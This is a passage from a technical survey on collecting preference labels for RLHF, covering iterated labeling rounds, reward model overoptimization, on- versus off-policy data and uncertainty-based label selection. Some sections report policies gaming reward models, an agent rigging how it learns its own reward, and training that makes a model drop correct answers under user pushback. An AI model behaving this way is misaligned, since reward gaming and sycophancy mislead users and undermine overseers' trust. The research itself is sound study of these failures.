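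The researchers gathered three data sets in turn, each from stronger models than the last, and later tested a reward model trained on all three data sets.

| Data set | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of, usually, 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
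| Online | RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The falling accuracy fits the view that good responses are harder to tell apart, even after labelers have judged many of them. But the online set is also the smallest, so having fewer labels may explain part of the decline.

In each online round, the researchers trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons on its responses, added them to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. RLHF tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, which would also reduce the variety of the next batch of comparisons, so they deployed several policies at once, from different stages of training and different rounds.

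Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained on the first two data sets alone. The researchers measured this with Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. In this first comparison, the online policies also had the advantage of about 20% more data and better training settings.

A controlled experiment removed both advantages by training two policies with identical settings. One policy's reward model learned from the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other's learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three data sets. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the size of the data set doesn't explain the gain.

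Other differences remain. Bai and colleagues caution that the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of which outputs were labeled. The two policies also trained on different prompts, because each run took prompts from its own comparisons. Only a third of the mixture came from the online policies, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weekly updates added beyond rejection sampling, which doesn't require a retrained policy.

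Online training did not eliminate overoptimization either. If the reward model's predictions were exact, each additional point of reward would raise a policy's Elo score by about 174 points. The Elo scores from crowdworkers' choices did not match these predictions, and the researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the shift in the policy's outputs.

The labeling task itself can leave few labels in the high-reward region, as happened with the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and continued each conversation with the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained few sophisticated replies to harmful requests. Early policies became overoptimized for harmlessness and, for example, recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues proposed asking people to choose the best response instead. Without such a change,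 labels on a newer policy would still have come mostly from conversations that people had steered toward harm.

### What to keep from one round to the next

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) systematically tested the choices within a round. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A simulated labeler with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. The researchers ran each combination of choices with eight random seeds, except for one combination that they ran with four.

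| Choice | Options | Outcome by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | All batches pooled; the newest batch only; equal samples from every batch, 1,000 in total | Pooling gave the highest true quality. Sampling did slightly better than the newest batch alone. |
| Score used to train the policy | The newest reward model's score; the average or the lowest of all rounds' scores; the score from one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70 million parameters. With 160 million, the average and the lowest score came close to pooling the data. |
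| Starting point for the policy | The original policy; the latest policy; a point between the previous round's start and end | Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. |

In the first round, true quality fell sharply, to below zero on the simulated labeler's scale, once the policy's KL divergence from the original passed about 200. By the fourth round, quality stayed positive at those divergences under all three ways of combining comparisons, as long as the policy restarted each time. Pooling's advantage was clearest at divergences between 50 and 200.

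The starting point mattered because overoptimization can carry over between rounds. A policy that continues from the latest version keeps any bad behavior it learned from the previous reward model, and further training has to remove it. Its outputs have also become less varied, which leaves less good behavior for training to reinforce. Policies that continued this way overoptimized again in the second round, and their average quality did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from an intermediate point produced steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting discards the bad behavior, but each round then repeats the same training and can't build on the policy's earlier progress.

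Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth round under every combination. Wolf and colleagues also put the reward model's scores and the simulated labeler's scores on a common scale and compared their full spread. The mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round, even in rounds where the average scores had moved closer together, so a developer who watches only the average could miss it.

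The experiment optimized unusually hard against its reward models. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, and the policies moved much further from their starting point than those of Bai and colleagues, whose KL divergence typically stayed below 100. Developers who stop optimizing earlier would see less of the collapse that new rounds prevented. The reward models also had little data, with 1,000 comparisons in the first round and 4,000 after pooling in the fourth. Gao and colleagues' models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance, so Wolf and colleagues may have tested pooling at the data sizes where it helps most.

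### Collection rounds in a deployed product

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model that Meta developed from January 2024, eight of them after a public launch that July. After each release, the team drew conversations from recent traffic, had annotators compare responses, added the comparisons to the earlier data, and trained new reward models with 70 billion parameters. Seven of the eight post-launch versions increased engagement in week-long trials with randomly assigned users. Engagement measures how much people use a product, which can differ from how good they judge its responses to be.

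The team trained four successive reward models, each on all the data up to the date shown, and tested each one on comparisons from four batches. The figures are accuracies on conversations that annotators read but did not take part in.

| Reward model's data up to | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
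| October 18, 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 18, 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 29, 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within a month, a reward model that had ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly ranked only 57.2% correctly in the next batch. Adding that batch to its training data restored its accuracy without lowering it on older ones. When annotators chatted with the chat model themselves, accuracy on later batches was even lower, between 50% and 55%. These drops could have come from the changing policy, but users' conversations also changed, and the team adjusted its annotation guidelines slightly as the product evolved.

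Version 12 shows what can go wrong between batches. On user traffic, the reward model preferred its responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, it preferred them only 43.7% of the time. Users who engaged at all engaged 2.9% less, and emoji use had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy beyond the region where the reward model was reliable. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the limit. The next three versions improved engagement again, but the team also changed its data and annotation guidelines, so this is weak evidence for the 65% limit.

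Even a modest win rate from the reward model can overstate how often people prefer a new version. Before launch, the reward model scored each new version above the last 53.6% to 57.6% of the time, but people preferred the new version only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Limiting the win rate restricts the step size, which keeps the policy from moving too far before labelers have judged its new outputs.

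The prompts also go out of date, because a chat prompt includes the earlier turns of the conversation, some of which an older model may have written. The team trained two policies from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first produced 10.6% more engagement among active users and increased the breadth of engagement by 1.6%.

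### More labels or fresher labels

Repeated collection gives a developer more labels as well as fresher ones, and either could improve the policy. Ziegler et al. and Bai et al. both held the number of labels fixed in their comparisons and found that fresher labels helped. Ziegler et al. found this only for summarization, and the uncertainties about training runs and crowdworkers described above still apply.

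Wolf and colleagues' results allow a cleaner comparison, because a simulated labeler doesn't improve with practice. When they used only the newest batch, the reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons in the fourth round, just as in the first. The policy was still much less prone to overoptimization, so the gain came from which outputs were compared. Adding the 3,000 older comparisons improved the policy further. Older labels may be especially useful when the policy restarts each round, since it begins by producing the kind of output that labelers judged in the first round.

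These results don't settle how best to use a fixed number of labels. Using only the newest batch in the fourth round still required 4,000 labels in total, because the earlier batches trained the policies that produced it. Wolf and colleagues did not test the natural alternative of labeling 4,000 pairs from the original policy and training once. The equal-sized experiments with human labelers come closer to answering this, and they favor spreading the labels across rounds.

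Meta's figures suggest that a team with little data benefits from almost any labels, but that once it has a lot, it gains mainly from labels on its latest model's outputs. Three further batches raised reward model accuracy on the September comparisons by only 1.7 percentage points, from 72.5% to 74.2%. Adding the December batch raised accuracy on the December comparisons by 12.3 points. The conclusion about teams with a lot of data rests on one product and on reward model accuracy, not on a direct test of the resulting policies.

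### When the policy influences its own reward

Once labels come from the policy's own outputs, the policy partly determines what its reward model learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can be dangerous when a single agent both learns its reward function and tries to maximize it. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The child earns a reward of 10 for becoming a banker under the banker goal, but only 1 for becoming a doctor under the doctor goal.

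If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. The true reward function $R$ depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the agent's history $h$, its record of actions and observations, serves only as evidence about that environment:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

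Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal, so the child asks the mother. The child would do so even if asking her cost 1 point under either goal, since the remaining 9 still exceeds 1. This process is riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy $\pi$ cannot change the reward function it expects to learn. With $\bar R_h$ for the average reward function after a complete history $h$, this means that

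$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\left[\bar R_h\right] \text{ is the same for every policy } \pi$$

from any point in the agent's history onward.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. For example, suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is to be rewarded for winning. Before the flip, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The chance that a win for white is rewarded remains one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent gains by reversing the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

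Repeated RLHF would be close to uninfluenceable if labelers had fixed preferences and the reward model learned them perfectly. In practice, two different policies would give labelers different outputs to judge, which would produce different reward models, so the process is riggable in the formal sense. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

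The incentive to exploit this is mostly absent from batch collection. Their agent maximizes reward under whatever reward function it will eventually learn, so it can gain reward by changing that function. In a batch procedure, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, so an output is rewarded only for its current score and not for its effect on later labels. Even in Ziegler and colleagues' continuous procedure, each summary was scored by the reward model as it stood at the time. The objection would apply again to a policy that planned across rounds and chose outputs to shape later labels.

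A policy's influence on its later labels can do damage even when the policy has no incentive to exert it. Labelers rewarded the copied summaries, so the policy produced more of them, and labelers then had mostly copied summaries to choose from. Once a policy's outputs have become uniform, labelers have no alternative to prefer.

Repeated rounds of labeling and retraining also may not converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy against it, labeling that policy's outputs and refitting would produce the same reward model. Known guarantees of convergence require, among other things, that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's outputs. PPO doesn't ensure this, because a slight change in scores can make a very different policy the best one. A stable reward model could also be poor, as in the earlier example of the crawling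 robot.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a general remedy. The agent would pursue the reward function that people would have taught it if it had followed some fixed default policy. Nothing the agent does can change that reward function. A literal application to RLHF, with the starting model as the default policy, would collect labels only on the starting model's outputs. This would remove the policy's influence on its reward, but labelers would never see what the optimized policy produces, just as in the offline procedure.

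## When labels on other models' outputs work as well

A new human label costs about as much on another model's outputs as on the policy's own. Off-policy data save money when someone has already labeled them. UltraFeedback, for example, covers about 60,000 prompts, with answers from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4, and developers can reuse it across training runs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing comparisons from *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an earlier open model, to train Instella-MoE. Accuracy on benchmarks fell at first, although the same recipe had caused no such drop in a model with a more conventional design. After the developers switched off two mechanisms configured for earlier stages of training, the comparisons improved the model's answers without harming its reasoning.

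Off-policy data can also contain better answers than the policy currently produces. Suppose a policy solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. If a developer samples two answers to each of 60,000 such problems, only about 120 pairs will contain one correct and one wrong answer. A stronger model that succeeds half the time would produce about 30,000 such pairs.

### Coverage

Researchers discuss this difference in terms of coverage, meaning whether the data include the outputs that a good policy would give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a worst-case definition. With $\mu$ for the source of the labeled outputs, the data cover a policy $\pi$ if

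$$\max_{x,\,y} \; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C$$

for some reasonably small number $C$. If the largest ratio is 1,000, the policy gives some output 1,000 times as often as the source does. Coverage is global if one value of $C$ works for every possible policy. It is local if $C$ only has to work for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model.

Song and colleagues proved that DPO can fail without global coverage, while RLHF with a separate reward model needs only local coverage. RLHF samples outputs from the policy during training, so it can penalize outputs that stray from the starting model. DPO computes its loss only on stored outputs, so it can make outputs outside the data more probable without penalty.

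Local coverage can still be poor. A policy with a KL divergence of only 5 from a weak starting model can give half of its probability to an output that the starting model produces about once in 88,000 attempts, so fresh samples from the starting model would almost never include it. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that, in a simplified setting, DPO doesn't change the probability of a good output if the comparisons never include it. Real language models can do better, because a label on one output also affects similar ones. Song and colleagues show that DPO can reach good outputs absent from the data this way, but only if the model generalizes correctly from the labeled outputs.

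Sampling again from an improved policy is another way to get better coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified class of policies. For this class, the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when all the outputs come from the starting policy, but only as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ when each batch comes from the latest one. For an error of 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and about 4.6.

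Both factors multiply a coverage constant, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the best one. The first on-policy batch must be large enough to overcome that constant, so a weak starting policy still requires many labels. Kim and colleagues also propose choosing outputs according to a design that a developer can calculate before training. In their theory, this method does not depend on coverage and needs only two rounds. Well-chosen off-policy outputs can therefore replace many rounds of sampling, at least in the simplified setting.

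### The 2024 comparisons of online and offline training

On-policy sampling did better in most early studies. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and online training, using a simulated labeler with 11 billion parameters and policies with 770 million. The offline method trained the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The online method used the same comparisons to fit a preference model, which then judged new outputs from the policy throughout training. At equal KL divergence, the online policies were generally better on all four data sets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

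The researchers then shuffled all the outputs from an online run and used them for offline training. This barely helped, except on the chat data, so wider coverage alone could not explain the gap. Offline training also worked poorly on outputs from a finished, high-quality online policy, but it worked better on outputs that resembled those of the starting policy.

These results concern which outputs the policy trains on. They don't show that a developer needs more human labels, since the online method used no extra labels from the simulated labeler. A developer with a fixed set of human comparisons can gain some of the same advantage by fitting a reward model to them and using it to evaluate the policy's new outputs. But Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the labeled data.

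Studies from 2025 and 2026 had the same judge label both on-policy outputs and other models' outputs, and compared more tasks and starting models. The advantage of on-policy data depended on the task and the starting model.

### Mathematics, coding and open-ended tasks

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT using DPO. Their off-policy data were pairs of stored answers to the UltraFeedback prompts. For the on-policy data, they sampled answers to the same prompts from each model before training it. A reward model with 27 billion parameters scored these answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a comparison. These data became less on-policy as training went on.

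They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. For Llama-3.1, on-policy data gave a win rate 5.7 percentage points higher than off-policy data on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding. Off-policy data did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain the pattern.

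The researchers then drew from the two sources with equal probability, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. They repeated the experiment with HelpSteer2, another public data set. The table shows the overall win rates.

| Training data | Tülu-3, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1, UltraFeedback | Tülu-3, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5% | 24.4% | 8.5% | 24.4% |
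| Off-policy only | 14.2% | 27.9% | 14.7% | 24.8% |
| On-policy only | 15.2% | 27.3% | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| Half of each | 20.6% | 29.4% | 21.1% | 29.1% |

The two pure data sets performed almost equally well overall, and an equal mixture of them beat both in every column. The mixture also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks, though only by about a point or less. Other mixing ratios did worse.

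Other models' outputs probably helped because many of them were better, as the argument about coverage implies, and not because they were more varied. Li and Khashabi tested the effect of variety by making Llama-3.1's own samples more varied, either by asking for different answers or by sampling more randomly. Both methods lowered the win rate, to as little as 21.4%, and the reward model scored these samples much lower than the answers in the mixture. Keeping only the best-scoring 40% of the off-policy data improved the mixture further.

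A single reward model, rather than people, labeled all of these comparisons, using the same standard throughout. This matters most for open-ended tasks like creative writing and recommendations, where people disagree. The results on those tasks are weak evidence of how well human labels would work.

### A test for the stage a model has reached

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found even larger differences between starting models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) for two rounds of DPO. Each round used either UltraFeedback answers or outputs from the model at the start of that round. PairRM, an automatic preference model, labeled both kinds of data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

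| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

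Llama-3 always gained more from its own outputs, and Phi-2 always did better with UltraFeedback. Zephyr gained most from UltraFeedback in the first round and from its own outputs in the second.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely produces good answers and needs varied data to learn what people prefer. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already produce good answers and needs high-quality comparisons to refine them.

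They also propose a test for which stage a model is in. For each prompt, a judge compares each of two outputs from the model with each of two from the off-policy data. If the model's outputs win more than half of these comparisons, the model is in the second stage and should train on its own outputs.

Before training, Llama-3's outputs won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round of off-policy training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's outputs won 66% and Phi-2's 25%. Llama-3's samples therefore included better answers than UltraFeedback did even before training, Zephyr's did only after that round, and Phi-2's did not at either point.

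To check the roles of variety and quality, the researchers trained Zephyr on outputs from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's answers but less varied. In the first round, training on Llama-3's outputs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, while training on UltraFeedback raised it by 12.7. After a round on UltraFeedback, a second round raised the win rate by 8.6 points with Llama-3's outputs, 3.0 with more UltraFeedback data, and 12.5 with Zephyr's own outputs. Quality therefore does not account for the whole advantage of on-policy data.

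The test correctly identified the better kind of data in eight of the nine cases in the table. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when Zephyr's outputs won 58% of the comparisons but UltraFeedback helped more. Corrected for length, the win rate of Zephyr's outputs would have been only 46%, so PairRM may have ranked them higher because they were longer. The test was also right in all six cases with two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, but their win rates never reached 10% and some of the differences were small.

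When the researchers replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, the test again picked the better kind of data in eight of nine cases. In the one failure, which was severe, Llama-3's outputs won 66% of the comparisons after an off-policy round, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

### What else other models' outputs teach

Other models' outputs are not always better for training than the policy's own. *CroCo* (2026) reports that EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from comparisons between another model's outputs, far less than from comparisons between its own. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the outputs, not their quality. However, the other model had only a third as many parameters, so worse answers may explain the difference.

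In experiments by Pan and colleagues, the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the quality of the rejected one. They used a reward model to sort answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different pairings. With the worst answer always rejected, raising the quality of the chosen answer from low to best increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected answer varied.

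They also replaced some of the rejected answers with samples from the policy. Doing this for 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% added nothing. These results suggest that a small amount of on-policy data is enough, but that it can't make up for poor chosen answers.

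*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that the chosen answers need not be better than the policy's own. Geng and colleagues trained the same Tülu model to prefer answers from a model with 3 billion parameters over answers from one with 1.5 billion. The resulting model matched Tülu 3, a leading open model, on the average of 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's developers had used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of labels from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues paid for no labels. They used model size as a rough guide to quality and always chose the larger model's answer, though they note that the smaller model's might occasionally be better. They found that the chosen answers had to be about as good as the policy's, and that beyond this point the gap between chosen and rejected answers mattered most. Pan and colleagues found the opposite. When they varied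 the gap and kept the chosen answers fixed, the win rate changed by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. They used a different benchmark, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

A smaller experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how such training can overshoot. A language model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer was trained on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. It then averaged 81.1 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. The model learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but none of the pairs included an answer with too many. A person who saw the trained policy's outputs would have corrected this.

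A model trained on pairs from two different models can also learn differences between them that no one notices in the text. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO raised the rate at which Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected from 12% to 32%. In about half of the training pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

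Training on only those pairs produced a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels reduced it to 0.6%. The comparisons contained no examples of the behavior, and filtering out suspicious comparisons hardly helped. The effect was less than half as large when GPT-4.1 chose between answers from 23 models. Human labelers who compare different models' answers could cause a similar effect, because they would usually choose the stronger model's answer, but Blank and colleagues did not test human labels. Comparing two outputs of the same policy avoids this problem, though labelers may still reward flattery directly.

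### Reward models that cannot train a new policy

On-policy labels become off-policy when a developer uses them for a different model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model trained alongside one policy could train another. They trained a policy and a reward model together, collecting comparisons on the policy's behavior as it improved. They then froze the reward model, used it to train a new policy from a random start, and measured the new policy's true reward. A relearning failure occurs when the original policy performs well but the new one does not.

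Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 2,000 comparisons labeled by a program. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between batches of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they fitted ten reward models and trained five new policies with each.

Longer training improved the original policy but led to worse new policies. With 8 million steps, the comparisons mostly showed high-reward behavior, while with 1 million they covered poor, middling and good behavior more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model trained on the narrower data learned to rank good behavior but not to guide an untrained policy from stumbling to running. They did not test this explanation separately, and longer training caused no such failures in a simple grid world.

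A different failure occurred in a second grid world, where a narrow gap joined two rooms. The agent earned reward for staying in one room, so the comparisons contained little about the other. Single reward models sometimes gave very high scores to places in that other room, and new policies went there. The new policies did substantially worse than the originals almost as often as they did substantially better. Averaging five reward models partly canceled out such errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

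These failures can be avoided. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed reward functions and then trained new policies with them. The new policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance fell when the new policy trained for much longer than the original had.

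New language model policies rarely start from random behavior, so they need less guidance early in training than a simulated robot does. But a reward model trained only on a polished policy's outputs may still misjudge a new policy's ordinary mistakes. This is another reason to keep older labels, which also helped Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies.

### Which comparisons to buy

A developer can run Sun and colleagues' test with people before spending most of the labeling budget. With one comparison on each of 400 prompts, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish Llama-3's 62% or Zephyr's 40% from an even split. Labelers should also see answers of similar length, given how the test went wrong for Zephyr.

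If the stored answers clearly beat the policy's outputs, the existing labels on them are the better choice, because new labels on the policy's outputs would mostly rank poor answers against each other. If the policy's outputs win, the stored comparisons mostly rank answers worse than its own, so new human labels should go to its outputs. When neither clearly wins, Li and Khashabi's results favor an even mixture of both kinds of label.

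The type of task is a less useful guide. On-policy data helped most with mathematics and coding, but programs can check many of those answers, so developers need fewer human labels there. On open-ended tasks, off-policy data did better by about three points in the 2025 results, which used labels from a reward model. In the older experiments with human labelers, fresh outputs did better for summaries and helpful conversation. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the older experiments compared fresh outputs with an earlier policy's outputs, not a stronger model's.

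How hard the developer plans to optimize matters more. Li and Khashabi trained for a single pass through their data, and a policy that stays close to its starting point may never produce outputs that the stored comparisons don't cover. If the policy moves further, it needs labels on its new outputs, as the 81 headings show. When the labels will train several models, it also makes sense to keep comparisons from weak, middling and strong policies, because the next model may start anywhere in that range.

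## Choosing comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty

A developer who has decided which models' outputs to label still has far more pairs of outputs than people can label. Ten outputs for each of 10,000 prompts give 450,000 pairs. Many methods for reducing the number of labels needed send people the pairs the reward model is most uncertain about. Such a method needs an estimate of the uncertainty and a selection rule, a formula that uses the estimate to choose the pairs.

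### Near-ties and missing knowledge

Suppose a developer trains ten reward models on the same labels, and each predicts the probability that a person will prefer the first output of a pair. For pair A, all ten predict 0.5. For pair B, five predict 0.9 and five predict 0.1, so the average is also 0.5.

Every model predicts that people will split evenly on pair A, so a label on it can't favor one model over another. On pair B, at least half of the models must be badly wrong, and a label helps to show which. If the person prefers the first output, the models that predicted 0.9 gave that answer nine times the probability that the others did, so their share of the total weight rises from 50% to 90%. Pair B therefore has epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels would remove, and pair A has none.

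Both the variance of the models' predictions and the expected information in the label capture the difference. The expected information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. A prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a prediction of 0.9 or 0.1 has about 0.47 bits. The expected information is thus 1 − 1 = 0 bits for pair A and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for pair B.

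| Pair | Predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| B | Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| C | Half 0.9, half 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.88 bits | 0.04 | 0.15 bits |
| D | Half 0.99, half 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.62 bits | 0.02 | 0.14 bits |

A rule that used only the average prediction would rank A and B equally and above C. Variance and expected information both rank A last, but they can differ on other pairs. Pair D has about half the variance of pair C but almost the same expected information, because a label to which half of the models gave almost no probability would be strong evidence against those models.

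### Estimating the uncertainty

The ten models in the example form an ensemble. They start from different random parameters and learn from the same labels, so they tend to agree where the labels determine the answer and differ elsewhere. Training several full language models takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually vary only a small part. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) freeze one pretrained language model and train several small networks, called heads, that each turn its internal representation of an output into a score. To keep the heads from all converging on the same answer, training penalizes each one for moving away from its own random starting point.

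*RewardUQ* (2026) describes two other ways to estimate the reward model's uncertainty with little compute. One trains several LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust a language model's layers. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, scores the same output several times, each time randomly switching off parts of the model's final representation.

Bayesian methods maintain a probability distribution over the reward model's parameters, from which a program can sample any number of models. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centered on the trained parameters. This normal distribution is narrow in directions where a small change in the parameters would make the observed labels much less probable, and wide where a change would hardly affect their probability. Calculating it requires a matrix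 with an entry for every pair of parameters, or almost 5 quadrillion entries for a model with 70 million parameters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the approximation only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters, so the matrix has about 262,000 entries.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) updates the distribution after every label. Its method, PreferenceEKF, uses an extended Kalman filter, which is common in robotics for tracking something hidden, such as a robot's position, from noisy measurements. PreferenceEKF treats the reward model's parameters as the hidden quantity and each label as a measurement.

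The program first trains the network briefly on a small set of labels and records the parameter values it passes through. It finds the 200 directions in which those values varied most and allows later changes only in these directions. The full parameters are $\theta = Az + \theta_*$, where $\theta_*$ is the parameters after the brief training, $A$ is the matrix of directions and $z$ is a vector of 200 adjustable numbers. After each new label, the filter compares the label with the Bradley-Terry prediction, uses the difference to update its estimate of $z$, and narrows the distribution around that estimate. To measure uncertainty, the program draws 100 values of $z$ and converts each into a complete reward model.

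The filter doesn't need to revisit old labels, which made it about five times as fast as an ensemble of five models. But Zhou and Biyik mostly used very small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

Most of the theory uses a simpler model in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that a language model's internal representation can supply these features, of which there are 4,096 in a typical model with 7 billion parameters. Fitting comparisons then becomes logistic regression on $z$, which here stands for the difference between the two outputs' features. The uncertainty about a pair is

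$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

The sum runs over the pairs people have labeled, $p_s$ is the predicted probability for pair $s$, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The matrix $V$ measures how much information the labels provide about each combination of features. A near-tie adds the most because $p(1-p)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$.

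Suppose there are two features, length and politeness, and $\lambda = 1$. People have labeled 96 near-ties that differ by one unit in length and not at all in politeness. The entry of $V$ for length is then 1 + 96 × 0.25 = 25, and the entry for politeness is still 1. The uncertainty about another such pair is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, but it is 1 for a pair that differs only in politeness, by one unit, so a label on the politeness pair would teach the reward model much more.

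### Selection rules

The simplest rules select the pair with the greatest disagreement or the greatest expected information. With $p_\theta$ for the prediction of a model drawn from the ensemble or distribution, and $h$ for entropy, these quantities are

$$\text{disagreement} = \operatorname{Var}_\theta\left[p_\theta\right], \qquad \text{information gain} = h\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[h(p_\theta)\big]$$

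Zhou and Biyik tested both, along with the entropy of predictions, using five ways of estimating uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five.

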